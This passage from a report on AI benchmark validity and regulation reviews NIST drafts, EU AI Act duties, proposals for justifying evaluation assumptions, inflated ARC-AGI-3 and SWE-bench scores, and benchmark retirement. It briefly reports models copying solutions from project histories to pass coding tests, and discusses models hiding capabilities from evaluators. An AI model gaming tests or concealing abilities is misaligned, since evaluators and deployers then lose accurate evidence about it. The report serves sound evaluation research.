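| Methods | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |

The one regulation in each row is the European Union's. Assumptions come last overall, as they did in the 20 reports on frontier models.

The table gives one point for either a legal duty or a recommendation, so it doesn't show what is legally required. Its "regulations" include a Brazilian bill that was not yet law and a voluntary Singaporean framework. Several of the texts have also changed. President Trump had already repealed the American executive order when the survey appeared, and his administration later told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, which had earned a point in all three rows. The EU's points are based partly on the third draft of a code that has since been finalized.

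### NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks

The most detailed American text on benchmarks is NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary document that NIST published as a draft on 30 January 2026. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, including deployers, so the intended audience includes a tax authority choosing a model.

Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST advises evaluators to start by documenting the capability they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should then record what each benchmark measures, and whether it matches their goal directly or is only a proxy. The tax authority would have to write that it wants to know how well a model helps callers, and that the advisers' questions are a proxy for this. Writing this down might prompt someone to ask how callers' questions differ from the advisers'.

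NIST also says in the draft that automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, stable over time and easy to verify, and less well when people take part in the task. An adviser can verify an answer about tax law, but callers' conversations have little structure and the rates change. The authority would therefore need another kind of test as well, by these criteria.

NIST wants evaluators to report their uncertainty and make "qualified claims" that don't extend a result beyond its intended scope. Under this guidance, the authority could write that the model correctly answered 90% of 1,000 complete questions from tax advisers, give or take two percentage points, but not that it "gives accurate tax advice".

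A final version does not seem to exist yet. NIST's list of announcements included none in early December 2026, but the list also omits the January draft, so this is weak evidence.

Voluntary guidance would become binding on a supplier if a government agency wrote it into their contract. NIST's AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, to support evaluation during procurement.

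### Objections to the draft

NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received, so the known objections come from organisations that posted their own.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that a benchmark's accuracy figure does not show whether a system is reliable. It draws on a study by a team that includes Kapoor and Narayanan. Suppose two AI agents each average 70% on 100 tasks. The first always fails the same 30, while the second has a 70% chance of success on every task in each run. Over five runs, the first succeeds every time on 70 tasks, but the second does so on only about 17. A deployer could assign the first agent's 30 failed tasks to staff, but could not do this with the second because nobody knows in advance which tasks it will fail.

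The researchers therefore want evaluators to run each task several times, vary the wording of instructions and report how severe the failures are. They also want every claim to include a fact about deployment, namely whether the system will assist a person or act alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for the first use and far too low for the second. In their study of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary, and the models are now at least a year old, but the example of the two agents doesn't depend on these findings.

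The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups object that an evaluator could follow the draft's practices carefully and never test for discrimination. For its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA tried out the guidance by testing whether language models steer homebuyers of different races towards different homes. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure.

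The groups want NIST to recommend such tests wherever a system could affect people's housing, jobs or credit, and to require monitoring after deployment. They also ask for advice on what to do if a test shows that a system is unfit for its purpose. Their trial supports their request for human checks, because reading the raw data by hand revealed invented facts and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. But AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance, so any "requirement" in it would bind only organisations that had agreed to follow it, unless a law or contract made it compulsory.

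The Box Commons, a smaller group, raises two further gaps in the NIST draft in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). It notes that the draft gives no guidance on how often to repeat an evaluation or what should trigger a new one. An obsolescence criterion would supply the trigger. It also thinks the advice on qualified claims assumes technical readers, even though insurers and others with no training in statistics increasingly act on results. NIST had such readers in mind when it invited comments, but a confidence interval alone does not show an insurer what the test left out.

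### Choosing a test and interpreting it

The international network of government AI institutes finished its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the EU. The guidance is voluntary and is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests.

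Much of the advice in *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is about how well a benchmark fits the construct it is meant to measure. The network asks evaluators to record whether the benchmark measures that construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts a later outcome. If it is only related, they should gather evidence for the connection from experts and actual uses. They should also acknowledge what the test excludes and compare automatic scores with human judgement on a representative sample. The network warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily.

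The document excludes the "interpretation of results" from its scope, along with studies that compare people's performance with and without AI. An evaluator who followed it could tell the tax authority that the advisers' benchmark is related to good telephone advice but isn't a direct measure of it. The authority would have to look elsewhere for help in deciding whether 90% is high enough. This omission is defensible in a first document, since an acceptable score depends on the use, but interpretation is the step where context matters most.

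In August 2026, NIST published another voluntary draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which addresses custom assessments. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The framework is a four-stage method for turning an organisation's own objectives into a set of tests. The organisation runs "Events" with various "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. NIST intends the method to suit anything from a simple statistical model to an AI agent, and to help organisations measure real-world impact as well as performance.

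That flexibility makes it hard to tell whether someone has used the framework well. A tax authority could follow the stages with a poor objective and end up measuring the wrong thing precisely. Corporate Compliance Insights, an outlet for compliance staff, makes a similar point about the draft, saying that organisations should not aim to show that a system has "passed TEVV". It reports that NIST also cites Goodhart's law to warn against optimising a system for a particular benchmark. The comment period closed on 6 October.

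In November, NIST opened comments on a third draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much AI improves what people can do. Comments are due by 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use for AI. Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, as the British medical trial did, so they can test assumptions about outcomes.

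NIST has also been preparing material for a voluntary consensus standard on testing and evaluation. In an outline, it proposed submitting a draft to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector.

### Where European law binds

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that supply or use AI systems, but mostly does not cover the people who write benchmarks. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point to Article 10(2)(d), which applies to high-risk systems and covers assumptions about what the data measure and represent. Articles 13 to 15 cover information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 13 requires a provider's instructions to include the expected accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could change it.

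These duties become binding on the date the Act sets for each type of system. They would cover the rail operator's software for ranking job applicants. A helpline that only explains tax rules probably does not count as high-risk, so the tax authority could not rely on these duties.

Doubts about validity contributed to the Act's ban on AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, at work or in education. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Mukundan and colleagues note that one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before the legal articles) cites the scientific limitations of such systems. A high score on a benchmark of labelled faces does not exempt a system from the ban.

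In July 2025, the EU published the final version of its code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still by law evaluate any model that poses a systemic risk, and show by some other means that it has complied.

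Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. In it, they describe how they evaluated the model and explain their assumptions about how people will use it and build it into other systems. They must also give their reasons for accepting the remaining risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, which is close to an obsolescence criterion.

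This helps deployers less than it helps the AI Office. The reports concern large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, so "external validity" here means that a test reflects what a criminal or an uncontrolled system could do, not whether the model gives sound tax advice. Signatories also don't have to publish their full reports, only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

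### Declare, justify or stop

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a much stricter rule for dangerous capabilities. Regulators would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one to outside experts. Under the proposal, development should stop if a developer can't do this for a high-risk system.

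They list ten assumptions, three of them about models that already exist. These three are that evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause serious harm, that their test tasks are good proxies for the dangerous tasks, and that they have drawn out everything the model can do. The third is needed because a model that fails with a poor prompt might succeed with a better one.

A developer relying on the second assumption argues that its model can't carry out a dangerous task because it fails an easier proxy task. This works only if a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous one. A model that found another route to the dangerous result could fail every proxy and still be dangerous.

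The other seven assumptions concern future models. Developers hope to notice a warning sign, such as a weaker version of a dangerous ability, in time to stop. This assumes that the sign must appear before the dangerous ability, and that a large enough gap in computing power separates the two. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously. They are more hopeful about assessing misuse by criminals, because experts can study what criminals are able to do. For systems that act on their own, they do not see how a developer could show that its proxies are valid or that it has drawn out the model's full abilities.

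Declaring the assumptions is feasible. The list would fill a page or two, and developers could withhold anything that would help an attacker. Justifying the assumptions is much harder. Barnett and Thiergart want those for high-risk systems to hold "with very high probability". If the three about existing models were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 86%. To be 95% sure of all three, reviewers would need to be more than 98% sure of each. Experts would probably struggle to tell 95% from 98% reliably on a question such as whether a model has hidden abilities.

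Applying the rule strictly to the most capable models would stop their development now, because developers can't justify several of the assumptions, according to the proposal itself. People who think the danger is grave may see this as the rule's main advantage. Others will see it as a pause imposed through a reporting rule, and will want separate arguments for the pause.

A regulator could adopt just a milder part of the proposal. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations are worth running even when their assumptions are doubtful, as long as nobody uses them to argue that a system is safe. Under such a rule, a company could report that its model had failed a hacking test, but couldn't cite the failure as evidence of safety without justifying the test's assumptions.

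### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose a duty, which they call a Validity Case, for more ordinary systems such as those used in hiring, healthcare and legal assistance. An institution would state the exact claim on which it bases a decision, give the evidence and assumptions behind that claim, and explain where it stops applying. The system's provider would contribute its evidence and the known limits, and the deployer would justify the local use. The proposal has no legal force of its own, but it builds on binding provisions in the AI Act and voluntary ones in NIST's risk framework.

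Their example is an employer whose software predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. The employer takes a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. Accurate predictions show only how long applicants are likely to stay. People also leave jobs because of working conditions or better offers, so the prediction may have little to do with diligence. Even a sound judgement about diligence would not by itself justify rejection.

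More data of the same kind would not solve this. Let *o* be what the employer's records show, such as who left and when, and let *z* be a quality that the records do not contain, such as diligence. Any account of how the two go together has the form

*p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)*

The records determine *p(o)*, the frequency of each recorded outcome, but not *q(z | o)*, the chance that someone with a given record is diligent. Suppose 40 of 100 employees left within a year. Perhaps 30 of them lacked diligence, or perhaps only 5 did and the rest had long commutes. Both accounts fit the records perfectly, and a model that predicts departures well is equally accurate under each. To choose between them, the employer needs different evidence, such as a direct assessment of people's work, or a good reason to rule one out.

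Some systems could meet the standard. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease is clinically defined and leaves visible signs, and the software agreed well with eye specialists in a study of existing images. This supports the claim that it can detect the disease. A clinic that wants to use it for referral decisions would still need evidence from its own setting, for instance on whether its photographs are as clear as those in the study.

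When the evidence is insufficient, the consequences are more gradual than under *Declare and Justify*. The institution might have to restrict the use, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. The employer could still use the retention forecast to plan how many people to recruit, but drop the claim about diligence. This makes the proposal easier to adopt, since a regulator doesn't have to choose between full approval and a halt.

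The split between provider and deployer also matches what each knows, but the deployer's share could be a lot of work. A hospital may have the staff to check software against its own patients, but a small employer that hires six people a year has too few cases to validate the software it uses. It would have to rely on studies by larger employers and argue that its own jobs are similar. An independent reviewer would also need to know the field well enough to judge which missing factors matter.

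Employers might respond by going back to interviews. Mukundan and colleagues point out that interviews and work samples need validation too, and replacing the software would not remove the problem. But if a rule applied only to AI, an employer could avoid the paperwork by relying on a manager's impression, which may be less valid than the forecast. To prevent this, legislators would have to apply the duty to the decision, however the employer makes it.

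## What happens to the caveats after publication?

Suppose the tax advisers do everything the guidance asks and warn in their paper that every question is complete. A year later, a company announces a new model with "94% on the tax benchmark", and the tax authority reads the announcement instead of the paper. The company may have left out the advisers' warning when it copied the score, or the warning may be out of date because the law, the callers or the models have changed.

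### One score in three places

The ARC Prize Foundation makes ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals an AI agent has to work out by trying things. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The results differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and its best score was 62.7%. With an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9%.

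The foundation also repeats a warning from the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It adds that the games follow fixed rules and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says near the top that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A footnote explains that OpenAI used its own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*, lists the model's successor, GPT-6.2, at 100.00%. ARC Prize had promised to label results from the two harnesses, but this table has no column for the harness.

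| Caveat | ARC Prize's analysis | OpenAI's launch post | Leaderboard row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score depends on the harness | Both scores given | In a footnote, without the 62.7% | No |
| The score depends on how much the model reasons | Scores for all six settings | A note that scores are the highest at any setting | No |
| A near-perfect score is not proof of AGI | Yes | No | No |
| The games are simpler than the real world | Yes | No | No |

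The caveats that partly survived in the launch post are about how OpenAI ran the test. Those about what the score means disappeared.

The missing detail also affects comparisons. The post's results table puts the 99.9% beside 7.8% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the footnote describes only the newer model's harness. Readers need to know whether both models had the same settings, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much settings can affect scores. The post also quotes a member of the foundation saying that the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. The model used the adapter for that result too, and the baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level.

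The 99.9% score isn't false, and a company that will use the model with OpenAI's own settings may learn more from it than from 62.7%. The adapter runs were also faster and cheaper. Someone choosing between companies' models would prefer the standard harness, because it tests them all the same way. The launch post gives only one of the two numbers, so its readers can't choose between them.

The reported numbers also changed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, one of the foundation's founders gave the lower score as 66% in a post. The article also reports that a journalist at Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five changed figures. The model's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% later that day and then 4.2% again, so anyone who copied the 2% rate has a figure that OpenAI no longer gives.

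### When two reporters disagree

One launch can't show how often this happens. In their Evaluation Cards database, Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Many of the scores come from public leaderboards, so that party is often not the model's developer. But with a single source, readers have nothing to compare the score with, and a dropped caveat is hard to notice.

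In 181 cases, several organisations reported a score for the same model on the same metric, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. The paper also reports that a much lower share of all multi-party pairs, 7.2%, diverge, but many of those pairs presumably had no scores on a shared metric to compare.

The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and is not adjusted for sampling error. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and two testers run it once each under identical conditions. Their scores will differ by more than five points about a third of the time. With 10,000 questions this would practically never happen, but a real difference of three points would go unflagged. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be noise. The 14-point spread in GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 is too wide to be noise, since the benchmark has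 500 questions.

Published results can also differ because testers score the same behaviour differently. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer whenever Fable 5 refused, and that the combination came first on the firm's index. Fable 5 ranked much lower where testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. A deployer needs the result that treats refusals the way its own service does, and it can identify that result only if the scoring rule appears beside the score.

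### Four ways to go out of date

A caveat can also reach the reader intact and still mislead, because a benchmark can age in ways that its developers did not describe.

- **Concept shift** is a change in what the construct means. In hate speech, for example, words take on new meanings within a community, so a post that raters once marked harmless may now be an insult.
- **Distribution shift** is a change in what people type while the construct stays the same. One developer told Li and colleagues that online communities keep finding new ways around the safeguards that detect harmful content, so old examples stop resembling new ones.
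- **Leakage** of test items into training data can include the answers. In an example from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a programming problem and reproduced details of the correct fix, including the line numbers.
- **Saturation**, when a test can no longer separate the best models, can come quickly. According to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, every leading model tested scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. By November 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all above 97%.

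Outsiders can look for leakage and saturation by testing models or comparing published scores. Noticing either kind of shift requires watching how people use the system, which benchmark developers can seldom do. This may be one reason there are better figures for saturation than for the others.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best model's score with the fifth best:

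*R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference*

*saturation index = exp(−R²)*

If the gap is small compared with what chance could produce, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. The index was at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for "high", for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

OpenAI's launch post, for example, lists six models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The best score is 96.0% and the fifth best is 93.7%. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test had the square root of its actual number of questions, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. This reduces 198 questions to about 14 and gives an index of 0.93, or "very high". With all 198 questions, the index would be 0.34, or "moderate", and the difference between the best and fifth-best scores would still not be statistically significant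 by an ordinary test.

When the researchers used the full number of questions instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five bands, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The "nearly half" figure is therefore less firm than it sounds, and the study is more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high even when five models are all stuck at 30%. A new kind of model could then make the benchmark useful again.

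Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, though only four benchmarks did this. Benchmarks put together by experts seemed to take longer to saturate, and the paper cites ARC-AGI as one that had resisted saturation. By November 2026, however, the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5% on its first version.

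Saturation can be good news. If models score close to the maximum on a valid benchmark, they have learned to do the task, and a deployer that needs only this task can choose the cheapest of them.

### Expiry dates

Four of the five developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed had no plans to update their benchmarks. One of the four had meant to, but lost the incentive because he never heard whether anyone was using his benchmark. Another, who worked on mental health, would have needed new data that was hard to obtain. The fifth developer expects anything public to leak, so he estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes and treats building benchmarks as recurring work.

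An expiry date is easy to understand, but it is a guess, because a dataset may leak within a month or stay useful for years. An obsolescence criterion is based on a condition instead of a date, but none of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored contained such a criterion.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) lists seven reasons to retire or repair a benchmark: saturation, leakage, changes in meaning, statistical bias, too many wrong labels, a task that no longer matters, and assumptions that no longer hold. It recommends that developers plan for retirement when they create a benchmark, but leaves the exact thresholds to others.

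Without a threshold, people can argue indefinitely about whether the time has come. A usable criterion would name something that can be observed, the level at which it counts, who will check it and what readers should then do with old scores. The tax advisers could write:

- The answers follow the law of the 2026 tax year. After any change in rates, do not use the scores until an adviser has checked the affected answers.
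- Each January, we will write 200 new questions. If a model scores over ten points lower on them than on the old ones, treat its old score as inflated.
- If the five best models are within the margin of error, stop using the benchmark to choose between them.
- A score applies to the model as tested. Test again after further training or after adding a search tool.

With 200 questions, results would rarely cross the ten-point threshold by chance alone. A tighter threshold would need more questions, which would cost more money.

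Developers may also abandon a benchmark or have a reputation to protect, so San Joaquin and colleagues would let government agencies and industry bodies publish lists of retired benchmarks, and let developers appeal. They argue that the lists should depend on context. GSM8K, for instance, no longer distinguishes between the leading models, but it could still help someone choose a small model to run on a phone.

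### Benchmarks that were revised or withdrawn

*Deprecating Benchmarks* illustrates its method with partly fictional retirement notices for SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. The benchmark's real history since then includes better examples.

The first was a formal revision. Some tests rejected correct solutions and some problem descriptions were too vague, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each. Working with the team behind the original benchmark, it then released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* states that this version supersedes the earlier ones, so readers know which to use.

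In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. It had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. These make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers could hardly score above 84%. The record was then 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, and that every model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Among changes that failed the tests, METR's maintainers had found far fewer correct ones than OpenAI's audit would suggest, perhaps because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing.

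OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but retracted the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best model passed 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the broken ones. It could do so because some of the tests accept incomplete solutions, which means that faults can raise a score as well as lower it.

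OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-Bench Pro as a user of the benchmark, not as its maker. Other users had found problems too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped it from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* audits the whole set and judges 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. These findings were reported to the benchmark's online repository but got no reply.

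Some users repair their own copy of a benchmark so they can keep using it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research group removes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution. The group also publishes a dated list of changes with version numbers and notes whether each change is likely to affect existing scores. Readers can then tell whether two of the group's scores come from the same version of the benchmark.

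San Joaquin and colleagues want retirement notices to appear wherever the benchmark first appeared, much as journals mark retracted papers. They also want important users to be warned directly. Otherwise, a company that chose a coding model in 2025 for its score on SWE-bench Verified would see OpenAI's post only by chance.
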